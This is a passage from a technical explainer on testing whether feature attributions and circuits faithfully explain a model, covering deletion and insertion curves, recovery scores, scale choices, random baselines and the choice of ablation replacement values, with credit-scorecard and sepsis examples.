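Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model was more confident without the selected features, which DeYoung and colleagues call counterintuitive if those features were the reasons for its prediction. Negative sufficiency means that the model was more confident with the selected features alone than with the whole record. On questions about Wikipedia passages, the words that LIME selected had a sufficiency of −0.154.

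### Deletion and insertion curves

Comprehensiveness depends on how many features the tester removes. To avoid choosing a number, the tester can plot a deletion curve, removing features one at a time from the highest ranked to the lowest and recording the output each time. An insertion curve starts from a fully ablated record and restores the real values in the same order. *RISE* (2018) described both for image classifiers and summarised each by the area under the curve. A good ranking gives a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

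The scorecard's deletion curves are as follows:

| Order of deletion | After one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, Q, D (Shapley) | 0.450 | 0.231 | 0.119 | 0.267 |
| U, D, Q (gradient) | 0.450 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.279 |
| D, Q, U (Shapley reversed) | 0.690 | 0.450 | 0.119 | 0.420 |
| Mean of all six orders | 0.595 | 0.317 | 0.119 | 0.344 |

The Shapley order performs best, as it must when a model's log-odds are a sum of separate contributions. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) proved in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that this order stays optimal when the model applies an increasing function to the sum, so it is also optimal for probability.

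When features interact, a ranking by correct Shapley values can score lower than another ranking. In an example from Hama and colleagues, here with the interaction set to −1.5, three features raise the output by 3, 2 and 1 when switched on alone, but the first two overlap, so together they add 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Switching the features on in that order gives outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Switching on the third before the second gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which scores higher because the output rises sooner. Hama and colleagues don't regard this as an error in either measure. A Shapley value averages over every order in which the features can be switched on, whereas a curve follows only one.

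Some papers report the average fall in output instead of the average output, and call it the "area over the perturbation curve". Higher values are better for this measure, and the Shapley order scores 0.832 − 0.267 = 0.565. DeYoung and colleagues average the fall over cut-offs at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words so that they can compare texts of different lengths. Other papers, such as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, subtract the deletion area from the insertion area.

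There are several conventions for calculating the area under the curve. Joining the points of the scorecard's Shapley curve with straight lines and including the starting value gives an area of 0.386 instead of 0.267. The choice doesn't affect which ranking comes out best, but areas from two reports can't be compared unless both state their convention.

Scores from different models are hard to compare even under one convention. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) describes two linear models, each with four features and an output of 1. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With perfectly correct attributions, the output falls by an average of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer features. The highest score any ranking could reach was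 around 0.3 for one real text classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be near-perfect or mediocre, depending on the model.

Their remedy is to find the best and worst possible orders for each case and rescale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{worst}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}}$$

On the scorecard, the gradient order gets 0.92 and the average order gets 0.50. Trying every order is feasible only for short records, so Edin and colleagues also provide an approximate search, which took about a minute on one graphics processor for a text with a hundred features. Rescaling often changed which model looked best explained, but it rarely changed the ranking of attribution methods within one model. A hospital comparing two vendors' models therefore needs to rescale, but a lender can probably skip rescaling if it is only choosing between SHAP and LIME for its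 existing model.

### Recovery and the reverse check

For circuits, the usual score is recovery, the share of the full model's performance, above that of the fully ablated model, that the circuit keeps on its own:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{circuit} - \text{fully ablated}}{\text{full model} - \text{fully ablated}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C,x) - m(\varnothing,x)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M,x) - m(\varnothing,x)]}$$

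The right-hand form comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Here *m* is the measured output, *M* is the full model, *C* is the model with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The paper calls this score "faithfulness", a narrower use of the word than usual.

The formula works for input features too. Keeping only utilisation and enquiries leaves the applicant's log-odds at 0.8. Her log-odds are 1.6 with every feature intact and −2 with every feature ablated, so recovery is 2.8/3.6, or 78%.

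The reverse check ablates the circuit, leaves everything else alone and applies the same formula. The ideal result is 0, because ablating a circuit that contains everything relevant should remove the whole effect. Ablating utilisation and enquiries leaves 0.8/3.6, or 22%. In a purely additive model, the two results always sum to 100% in log-odds, so the reverse check adds no information.

The reverse check matters when either of two parts is enough, as with the sepsis alarm that high lactate or low blood pressure sets off. For a patient with both, keeping only lactate preserves the alarm, so recovery is 100%. Ablating lactate also preserves the alarm, so the reverse check gives 100% too, which shows that the explanation is incomplete. If the alarm needed both signs, keeping only lactate would give 0%, and so would ablating it. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two cases for model components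 to show that being sufficient for a behaviour is different from being necessary for it.

Recovery can fall below 0 or above 1. Rai and colleagues note that it exceeds 1 when the circuit outperforms the full model and is negative when the circuit does worse than the ablated model. Their circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task. Values above 1 are suspect because they often mean that the tester has removed parts that reduced the measured output.

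Recovery is also unreliable when the denominator is small. Suppose another applicant has high utilisation, which adds 1.8 to his log-odds, but few enquiries and little debt, which subtract 1.7. His log-odds are only 0.1 above the average applicant's, so utilisation alone "recovers" 1,800% of the difference. One such case can dominate an average of individual recoveries. The formula above reduces this problem by averaging the numerator and denominator separately before dividing.

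Another approach is to set a minimum denominator. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) did this for a normalised insertion score when comparing six models that detect whether a driver's eyes are open. Only 49 of 500 images met the minimum for all six models. Reporting that number matters because a conclusion about those 49 images may not apply to the other 451.

The two ablated runs must also ablate the same parts of the model. Naganna and colleagues' fully ablated run replaced all attention heads and neurons, but their circuit run replaced only neurons in the later layers and left attention and the early layers intact. An empty circuit could therefore score above zero. In the scorecard, the equivalent would be a circuit run that always kept utilisation, so that a circuit with no features recovered 1.8/3.6, or 50%. Their tests with random sets of neurons show how much of the score doesn't depend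 on which neurons are chosen, and the real circuit consistently beat the random sets. Naganna and colleagues also limit their claim to the later layers.

### Probability or log-odds

The scorecard's recovery is 78% in log-odds and 80% in probability. This difference is too small to matter, but for confident predictions the choice of scale can determine the result.

Another applicant has log-odds of 5, a default probability of 0.993, and the same utilisation as ours. Ablating utilisation lowers her log-odds by 1.8, as before, but her probability falls by only 3 percentage points, to 0.961, compared with 38 points for our applicant. The model uses utilisation in the same way for both, but if we scored the test in probability, utilisation would seem to hardly matter for the riskiest applicants.

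The same thing happens near zero, where a sepsis model is likely to place most patients. Lowering a patient's log-odds from −4.2 to −6 cuts the predicted risk to a sixth, from 1.5% to 0.25%, but this is a drop of little more than one percentage point. The average change in probability across all patients will therefore mostly reflect the few in the middle of the scale.

Measuring a feature's effect in probability also makes it depend on the order of removal. On the scorecard, removing utilisation first lowers the probability by 0.382, while removing it last lowers it by 0.331. The log-odds fall by 1.8 whatever the order.

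Research on language models has found similar effects. There, the counterpart to log-odds is the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores of two possible next words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) examined where a model recalls a fact about the subject of a sentence. With one way of altering the prompt, the ratio measuring how far the subject's last token stood out was 4.33 in probability but only 1.22 in logit difference. The paper also argues that measuring probability can miss components that push against the correct answer, because they can't lower the probability much further if it is already near zero.

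*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that probabilities also have advantages: they can be compared between models whose raw scores are on different scales, and they separate a change in one answer from a general shift in all of them. A lender's cut-off may also be a probability. It makes sense to compare features in log-odds and then report the probabilities, so readers can see whether the change would have affected the decision.

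### Checking which direction is good

With so many scores in use, some better when high and others when low, a reader needs to work out what each would be if nothing changed. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, show how easily this goes wrong. They audited SHAP and LIME on models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features. For each case they set the top *k* features to their means and computed

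$$F_k(x) = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x \text{ without top } k)|}{|f(x)| + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If ablation changes nothing, the fraction is 0 and the score is 1. But the paper says that a score near 1 means that ablation "noticeably shifts the prediction", and that a score near 0 means that the model does not rely on those features. This is the wrong way round. The paper's next remark, that very confident models push the score towards 1 because their output barely moves, agrees with the formula and contradicts that reading.

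On the scorecard, ablating utilisation gives 0.54 and ablating debt-to-income, the weakest of the three reasons, gives 0.83. The Shapley order averages 0.32 over the whole deletion, and the worst order averages 0.50. Lower scores indicate better rankings, so choosing the highest score would select the worst ranking.

The mistake affects the paper's conclusions. LIME's top three features for a neural network scored 0.984 for fidelity, which Ralinirina and colleagues take as proof that they are "genuinely important". By the formula, ablating those features changed the prediction by 1.6% on average, compared with 16% for SHAP's top three. The paper averages fidelity with a measure of stability to get a "Trust Score", and LIME beats SHAP on this network by 0.812 to 0.729. If the relative change were used as the fidelity score, SHAP would beat LIME by about 0.47 to 0.43.

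One result is ambiguous even with the direction corrected. For XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, the score with SHAP was 0.620 whether the audit ablated three features or 82. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence and infer that the choice of features made no difference. But 0.620 is a 38% change, and the top three features could have produced the whole change, which would count in the explanation's favour. Ablating three random features would distinguish between these possibilities, but the audit did not include that control.

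Dividing by *f*(*x*) causes further problems. If ablation raises a patient's risk from 2% to 6%, the score is −1, which is outside the implied range of 0 to 1. If *f*(*x*) is in log-odds, the score is undefined when the predicted risk is 50%, because *f*(*x*) is then zero.

### Random and reversed rankings

Removing almost anything from a record changes the output somewhat, so a fall in the output is evidence for an explanation only if it exceeds the fall from a random ranking. DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten random rankings for each model. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words. For a model that read reports of clinical trials, a ranking by attention weights scored −0.002 and random words scored −0.001, so the attention ranking had no measurable connection with the output.

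Well-known methods often fail this comparison. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP's average insertion score across the datasets was below the random baseline. That test replaced features with random noise, so the result may not apply to mean ablation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that supposedly drove a decision. Its deletion areas for two networks were 0.486 and 0.544, compared with 0.498 and 0.508 for random pixels. Without the random figures, a reader could not have known that the highlighted regions were uninformative.

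A straight line between the curve's endpoints can replace the random runs only if the model is additive. Hama and colleagues show that interactions push the average random curve above or below this line.

Testing the reversed ranking is an easy way to catch mistakes. If the ranking is informative, the random curve should lie between the original and the reversed one, as it does for the scorecard at 0.267, 0.344 and 0.420. If the reversed ranking does better than the original, the likely cause is a sign error or a score read in the wrong direction. If all three curves coincide, either the ranking is uninformative or the output can't change, for instance because the tester measured probabilities close to 1.

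For components, the control is a random set of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. This test is fairly easy to pass because the researchers searched for good circuits but drew the comparison sets at random. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. It randomly swaps the labels within each pair of test cases, repeats the entire selection procedure on the scrambled data, and checks whether the real result is still unusual. This comparison would also suit a vendor who searched through hundreds of features for the best explanation.

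### Reporting uncertainty

One applicant provides little evidence, because the scorecard's features can be ranked in only six orders and a random ranking matches the best one a sixth of the time. The tester therefore needs to use many cases and score the ranking in each.

A lender could copy the design of *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026). The paper drew 30 sales series at random from 174,685, without filtering for easy ones. For each series it measured the gap between the curves for the attribution ranking and a random ranking, then tested whether the average gap differed from zero. The attribution ranking was clearly better. For our applicant, the corresponding gap is 0.344 − 0.267 = 0.077.

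The number of cases can overstate the sample size when several come from the same person. *Beyond aggregate scores* used 500 images of only five people and treats each person as one observation. With five observations, its test could not produce a p-value below 0.0625, so no difference between models could reach the usual 0.05 threshold, and the paper calls its comparisons exploratory. A sepsis study with 10,000 hourly readings from 40 patients should likewise use a sample size of 40.

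The bootstrap is convenient for scores that are ratios of averages, such as recovery. The tester redraws the test cases at random with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times to see how much the score varies. Rai and colleagues used this method on their test sets of 200 prompts and counted a circuit as failing on a new version of a task only if the shortfall exceeded the bootstrap variation.

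The result can also depend on the tester's choices, which redrawing cases doesn't capture. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures these two sources of variation separately, first by redrawing the data and then by changing the intervention and the search settings. For a lender, the second step would mean repeating the test with averages from another quarter and checking how often the two reasons on a notice change.

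Retraining the model can also change the result. In the industrial inspection study, one type of network had Grad-CAM deletion areas of 0.544, 0.514 and 0.519 in three training runs, and a fourth run gave no valid number. That spread of 0.030 is nearly as large as the 0.036 difference between the first run's area and the area for random pixels. A lender that refits its scorecard every quarter would have to repeat the test each time.

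## Choosing the value that replaces an ablated feature or component

Most of the scorecard tests so far replaced a feature with its average over all applicants. Changing the replacement value can change which feature ranking scores best, even for the same model and applicant. A reader therefore can't interpret a score without knowing what replaced the removed features.

### How the replacement picks the winner

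Suppose the tester lowers each feature by one standard deviation instead of setting it to its mean. The log-odds then fall by the feature's weight, which is 1.2 for utilisation, 0.8 for debt-to-income and 0.5 for enquiries. The gradient order has the better deletion curve, with an average probability of 0.430 against 0.454 for the Shapley order. Under mean replacement, the Shapley order was better, at 0.267 against 0.279. Both tests are sound, because Shapley values describe the gap from the average applicant and gradients describe the effect of equal steps in each feature.

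The group that supplies the average matters too. Suppose approved applicants average −0.5 on utilisation, −1.0 on debt-to-income and 0 on enquiries. The falls in log-odds are then as follows:

| Replacement | Utilisation | Debt-to-income | Enquiries | Second reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Enquiries |
| One standard deviation lower | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Debt-to-income |
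| Average of approved applicants | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Debt-to-income |

Approved applicants have unusually little debt but a typical number of enquiries, so comparing her with them moves debt into second place. Her enquiries help explain why she is riskier than most applicants, and her debt helps explain why she is riskier than approved applicants.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024; posted December 2025) proves two propositions about this effect in linear models. If the test sets removed features to zero, integrated gradients, RISE, occlusion (which ablates one region at a time) and the gradient multiplied by the input get the best possible deletion scores. If the test adds uniform random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, get the best scores. Zeroing a feature changes a linear model's output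 by the feature's weight times its value, while adding noise changes the output by the weight times the noise, whatever the feature's value. The noise in the second proposition is between 0 and 1, so it raises a feature on average, and anyone copying the design has to check which direction counts as a fall.

A tester can accidentally favour one attribution method by using the same values for the method's reference input and the test's replacement. To avoid this, *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022), a study from the US lender Capital One, varied the two separately. It combined three attribution methods with several reference inputs and three replacement values on five tabular datasets, including one of 1,000 German credit records.

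### Zero, mean and median

Constants are the cheapest replacements, because each ablation takes only one extra run of the model.

Zero ablation measures what happens when a part contributes nothing. In a raw hospital record, a blood pressure of zero means the patient's heart has stopped. If the software has standardised the field, zero is the mean, so two reports of "zero ablation" may describe different tests. Inside a network, zeroing a component removes its constant contribution along with its variation. A participant in the online discussion *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation* argues that zero ablation is right for someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch.

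Mean ablation keeps the contribution that is constant across cases and removes only what varies between them. This suits an explanation of a single decision, since an applicant wants to know what set her apart from other applicants. But the mean can fail in at least three ways.

Setting a component to its mean can make it look essential even when it carries no information about any applicant, depending on how the model uses its value. Suppose a component is always +1 or −1, equally often, and the next step adds twice its square to the log-odds of default. The square is always 1, so the component adds 2 for every applicant. Its mean is 0, so setting it to the mean would remove the 2 and lower our applicant's probability of default from 0.832 to 0.401. Replacing its value with another applicant's would not change the probability.

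Averages of category codes are also poor replacement values. Suppose a lender codes housing as 1 for renting, 2 for living rent-free and 3 for owning, and these groups make up 40%, 10% and 50% of applicants. The average code is 2.1. If this average replaces each applicant's housing code, a boosted tree that splits at 1.5 and 2.5 will treat every applicant as living rent-free, which is the rarest group. If the software instead gives each category its own yes-or-no column, the averages are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, a combination that no applicant has.

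Hameed and colleagues allow only valid categories as replacements. When they use the median for numerical features, they use the most common category for categorical ones. They also add up the attributions of each categorical feature's columns, so that a feature such as housing has one place in the ranking. In the German data, 13 categorical features become 54 columns, and ablating those columns one at a time would produce people with two kinds of housing or none.

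The third failure affects correlated features. Take a patient in shock, with a systolic blood pressure of 75 and a pulse of 135, on a ward where the averages are 125 and 80. Replacing the patient's blood pressure with the average gives a normal pressure and a racing pulse. Real patients with those readings have other problems, such as a high fever or an abnormal heart rhythm. If the model has learned something like the ratio of pulse to pressure, ablation lowers that ratio from 1.8 to 1.08, while the average patient's is 0.64. The change in the risk score then partly reflects the model's response to a different illness.

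The median works well for skewed fields such as income, where a few very high earners pull the average above what most applicants make. It works poorly when most applicants share a value. If 90% of applicants have never defaulted, the median number of past defaults is zero, so ablating the field changes nothing for those 90%, even though a clean record may be keeping their risk scores low.

### Values from other cases

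Resample ablation replaces a component's value with its value from another, randomly chosen case, which keeps the usual range of values but breaks the link between each value and its case. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of networks, states the hypothesis being tested as the claim that the model's behaviour may depend on that range but not on which value goes with which case.

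Taking the replacement from a random donor case solves the problems of the squared component and the housing code, because every replacement is a value that some case had. It doesn't solve the problem of the patient in shock, because the donor will probably have a normal blood pressure, while the patient's pulse will still be 135.

Resampling adds noise because the result depends on which donor supplies the value. On the scorecard, resampling debt-to-income lowers the log-odds by 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 across donors. Resampling enquiries lowers them by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the features are independent and normally distributed, a test with one donor per feature will rank debt-to-income above enquiries 42% of the time. With 400 donors, the standard error of the 0.2 gap is about 0.05, small enough to separate the two features. Scores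 from resampling and mean ablation also aren't comparable. In an additive model, the average squared change in log-odds is exactly twice as large under resampling, because the donor's value varies as much as the applicant's own.

Resampling can also exaggerate how much a component matters, because the donor's value is evidence for the wrong answer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes a classifier with two possible inputs that relies on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of one half, for a log loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

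Researchers who study language models often take the replacement value from a prompt that differs only in the detail of interest, which keeps the rest of the case consistent. But Gao and colleagues point out that this test misses any part of the computation that is the same in both prompts. One of their coding tasks requires the model to remember a variable's name. Both prompts in a pair use the same name, so swapping activations between them misses the part of the circuit that copies it.

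### Values that fit the rest of the record

Conditional sampling replaces the ablated feature with values from cases that resemble this one on the other features, as conditional Shapley values do. For the patient in shock, it would use blood pressures from other patients with a pulse of 135 and similar laboratory results, many of whom are also in shock. The record stays plausible, and the test measures what blood pressure adds to the information in the other features.

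Conditional ablation, which replaces a feature with a value drawn from its distribution given the other features, can hide a feature that the model uses. Suppose a model's risk score depends directly on blood pressure, and a patient's reading is dangerously low. If the replacement is usually another dangerously low reading, the score will barely move, and a doctor might conclude that the model ignores blood pressure. Conditional Shapley values can make the opposite error by giving credit to features the model never uses.

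Picard and colleagues use a picture of a husky in snow to show how a realistic replacement can make a correct explanation fail an ablation test. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, and the explanation correctly highlights the background. If a tester removes the background and uses an image generator to fill it in, the generator will add more snow, because snow fits the rest of the picture. The classifier will still predict "husky", and the test will count this as evidence against the explanation.

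Like conditional Shapley values, this method requires a second model of how the features are related. Li and Janson mention approximations such as predicting a pixel from the patch around it, but any error in the approximation becomes an error in the test. The method mostly fails for components because the other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one neuron, so a replacement consistent with all of them would nearly restore the original value.

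### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose choosing the constant that disturbs the model least. Write *f*_A(*X*, *a*) for the output on case *X* when component *A* is set to *a*. The optimal replacement is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_A(X, a),\, f(X)\big)$$

where *D* is the set of cases under study and the loss 𝓛 measures how far the ablated output is from the original one. The importance of *A* is the average loss that remains at *a*\*. It answers a specific question: how close could this model have come to its usual outputs without knowing the value of *A* for each case?

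The argument for this definition separates two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the case. Spoofing is harm from the replacement value itself, which can make the case look like a different one or contradict what the rest of the model has computed. Only deletion is relevant to importance. Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values carry no information about the case, so they all delete the same information, and any damage beyond what the optimal value causes must be spoofing.

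Li and Janson also prove that no replacement chosen independently of the case can do less damage than *a*\*. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant in it. In the example of the squared component, *a*\* is +1 or −1, and the damage is correctly zero.

To measure how much spoofing the usual ablation methods add, researchers ablated each of the 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Small while it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For comparison, they also took replacement values from a deliberately chosen input, the same sentence with different names.

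| Replacement | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with the chosen donor |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By this estimate, spoofing accounted for two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and over four-fifths of the damage from resampling for the median component. The two methods ranked components about equally well, so the choice between them affected the size of the scores more than the order.

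The mean is the optimal replacement constant for an additive model such as the scorecard when the loss is squared error in log-odds. This is the best justification for mean ablation, but it doesn't extend to networks or boosted trees.

Finding the replacement constant *a*\* for one numerical field is easy because the tester can try a hundred values and keep the best. For components, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constants by gradient descent, which requires access to the model's internals. The constants also depend on what else the tester has ablated, so refitting them for every candidate in a search over many circuits would take too much computation.

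Some components have no neutral value. Every value of a housing code stands for some kind of housing, so the best constant is only the least misleading one. Li and Janson also acknowledge that optimal constants may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. On the sentence task, circuits with 1,000 connections had 62% lower loss when the excluded parts were set to optimal values than when they were set to their means. Li and Janson interpret this as less spoofing. Part of the reduction could also come from fitting the constants to the task, which gives the circuit help that the original model never had.

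### Retraining without the feature

A model that has never seen a replacement value during training may respond to it in any way at all. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore retrain the model on ablated data. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
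2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered images, five times for each setting.
4. Measure how far accuracy falls compared with removing random pixels.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" includes a control experiment that shows off-distribution damage. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. A new model trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived the removal, and the original model had failed because the images no longer looked like its training data. With retraining, several popular attribution methods identified important pixels no better than random rankings did.

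Like the retraining methods above, ROAR tests whether the remaining data are enough to make the prediction, not what the original model used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different model, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is removed.

Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data shows that the two questions can have different answers. They generated 16 features that share a common source of noise, of which only four also carry the signal, and fitted a linear model by least squares. Removing the 12 signal-free features quickly hurt the original model but did no harm after retraining. A least-squares fit will generally give those 12 features weight, because they help it subtract the shared noise from the other four. The test without retraining therefore correctly detected that the original model relied on them,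 though Hooker and colleagues treat this result as an error because it makes a bad ranking look good.

The replacement value can also give the model information when the explanation decides which values to remove. If an attribution method picks out lactate only for the sickest patients, a lactate exactly equal to the average identifies a very sick patient in the altered training data. The retrained model can learn this, in which case accuracy stays high and makes the explanation look poor. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another distortion, a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores for image explanations.

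Retraining time makes ROAR impractical for large networks, but it need not rule the method out for scorecards, which a lender can retrain in minutes. ROAR would help a lender decide which fields to stop collecting. It can't test the reasons given in one applicant's refusal notice, because it evaluates a retrained model instead of the one used to refuse the application.

### Models trained to accept masked inputs

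Alternatively, the developer can prepare the model in advance by hiding random features during training and marking them with a neutral value. The model learns that this value means "unknown", so the tester can later use it without taking the input outside the training distribution. The equivalent for components is dropout, which switches off random neurons many times during training, so zero ablation reproduces a familiar condition. Madsen and colleagues' "validity" condition holds by design when the model is prepared this way.

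The developer has to train the model with random parts missing before deployment, because retraining an existing model produces a different model. Li and Janson add a less obvious drawback, which is that this training favors networks that still work when parts are missing, so the network spreads the same work across many components. Each ablation then gives an accurate measurement, but every component matters a little and none matters much, so someone looking for a short list of reasons may not find one.

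Many credit and clinical models accept blank fields, but a blank is a neutral replacement only if the training process hid values at random. In hospital data, using a blank is usually a mistake. A blank lactate means that nobody ordered the test, often because the patient looked well. A model trained on such records will associate a blank with healthier patients, so blanking a high lactate adds evidence that the patient is well, in addition to removing the abnormal result.

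### Removing information without creating impossible cases

A replacement should remove the information in a region while keeping the picture similar to the images the model was trained on. Picard and colleagues tested how well 11 existing replacements do both, using two image classifiers and more than 20,000 explanations. The replacements included random noise, single colours such as black or the mean, local averages, and versions that preserve part of the image's frequency pattern. They measured removal by how much the classifier's raw scores shrank, and similarity by the picture's distance from the nearest training image in the classifier's internal representation.

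None of the existing replacements did well at both removing information and keeping the pictures familiar. Those that removed more information made the pictures more unfamiliar. The model often made a confident prediction even when a picture consisted entirely of replacement values, so a grey rectangle that looks empty to a person can still affect the prediction.

Deletion rankings of the attribution methods changed a great deal with the replacement, while insertion rankings were much more stable. That stability was poor evidence that insertion measured faithfulness, because an insertion curve starts from a fully ablated picture, and methods scored well if they quickly made the picture recognisable again. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data.

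One remedy is to search for an image that sets all the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer to zero, and to use that image as the replacement. It achieved a better trade-off between the two measures than the other replacements did. However, both measures are computed from the classifier's internal activations or outputs, so some of the image's advantage comes from being designed to set those activations to zero.

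These findings all concern image models. Ablating every feature of a scorecard applicant produces the average applicant, who is much more typical of real applicants than a grey square is of real images, so the 80% figure need not carry over to credit. It is more likely to be relevant to clinical records with many codes or closely linked vital signs.

Hameed and colleagues offer a simple check for tabular data. They train a second model on the same records with the outcomes shuffled, which shows how well a model performs without information. If ablation makes the real model perform worse than the second one, something other than lost information is probably responsible. Capital One's public guide to the method gives the same warning. The check catches only severe damage, because the real model can still outperform the second one when its inputs are far off-distribution.

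### Causal scrubbing's objections to the mean

Redwood Research objects to mean ablation even when its result looks reasonable. Redwood's causal scrubbing method turns an explanation into a list of permitted swaps. If a component is irrelevant according to the explanation, the tester may replace its value with the value from any other case. If the component is supposed to register only whether a number exceeds 3, the tester may swap its value between any two cases where the number exceeds 3, or between any two where it doesn't. The tester makes as many permitted swaps as possible, and performance should stay the same if the explanation is correct.

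The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* makes three objections to freezing a component at zero or at its mean:

- **It takes the model off-distribution.** The mean of a set of activations may be far from every activation in the set.
- **Its effect on performance is unpredictable.** Suppose an irrelevant module happens to push predictions up when frozen at its mean. On cases where the model usually guesses too low, freezing the module improves performance, and where the model guesses too high, it makes performance worse.
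- **It removes variation that the model may depend on.** Suppose a model trained with dropout normally uses modules M1 and M2, but switches to a backup, M3, when M2 goes silent. Freezing M2 at a mean of zero activates the backup, so M2 looks irrelevant. Giving M2 values from other cases would mislead the model and reveal that it depends on M2.

OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse models, which relies on mean ablation for its circuits, answers these objections in an appendix. Gao and colleagues reply to the first that going off-distribution matters only if the circuit depends on the frozen parts, and even then should hurt performance much more often than help. They reply to the second that unpredictable effects probably add noise and lower a circuit's score on average, so such effects are unlikely to make an explanation look better than it is. In response to the third, they also ablate the circuit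 itself and confirm that performance collapses. They say this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

They also concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, and that in early experiments, resampling the supposedly irrelevant parts was a much harder test to pass than mean ablation.

### Can off-distribution damage flatter an explanation?

The reply that damage usually hurts performance is persuasive for the test Gao and colleagues had in mind, which keeps the circuit and freezes everything else. If freezing does extra harm, the circuit scores worse than it should, so a good score can be trusted.

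In a comprehensiveness test, by contrast, any harm done by the replacement value itself makes the explanation look better, because a large fall counts in its favour. Hooker and colleagues' classifier collapsed after losing random pixels, which would have been an excellent result for an explanation that happened to name those pixels. The check that Gao and colleagues offer against the third objection is also a comprehensiveness test, so the more damage the replacement does by itself, the less a collapse proves. Ablating random sets of the same size would show how much of the collapse is specific to the circuit.

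That check can also miss the error it is meant to catch. Suppose an explanation of the three-module model names M1 and M3. Freezing M2 activates its backup, M3, so M1 and M3 perform well on their own. Ablating M1 and M3 makes performance collapse because the model always needs M1. The explanation passes both tests even though the model normally uses M2, not M3.

The argument barely applies to a single applicant. It concerns performance, which damage tends to lower, but a test of an adverse action notice measures a risk score, which an unfamiliar record could raise or lower.

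Even a test that keeps the circuit and freezes the rest of the network can mislead if the circuit was found by a search. Most ways of freezing a network may harm its performance, but an optimiser looks for the exceptions. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a February 2026 replication, tried the pruning method on a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. A commenter suggests that, in a large network, a search can select ablations whose errors cancel in a way that produces the right answer.

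The replication used small two-layer models and zero ablation, so it doesn't show that mean ablation fails as badly. Its author thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. However, the reply from Gao and colleagues depends on ablation damage being generally unhelpful, and the nonsense circuit shows that a search can make it helpful.

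Resampling can also let a wrong explanation pass. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples in which the swaps improve the model's performance on some cases and worsen it on others, leaving the average unchanged. Comparing outputs case by case would expose this cancellation.

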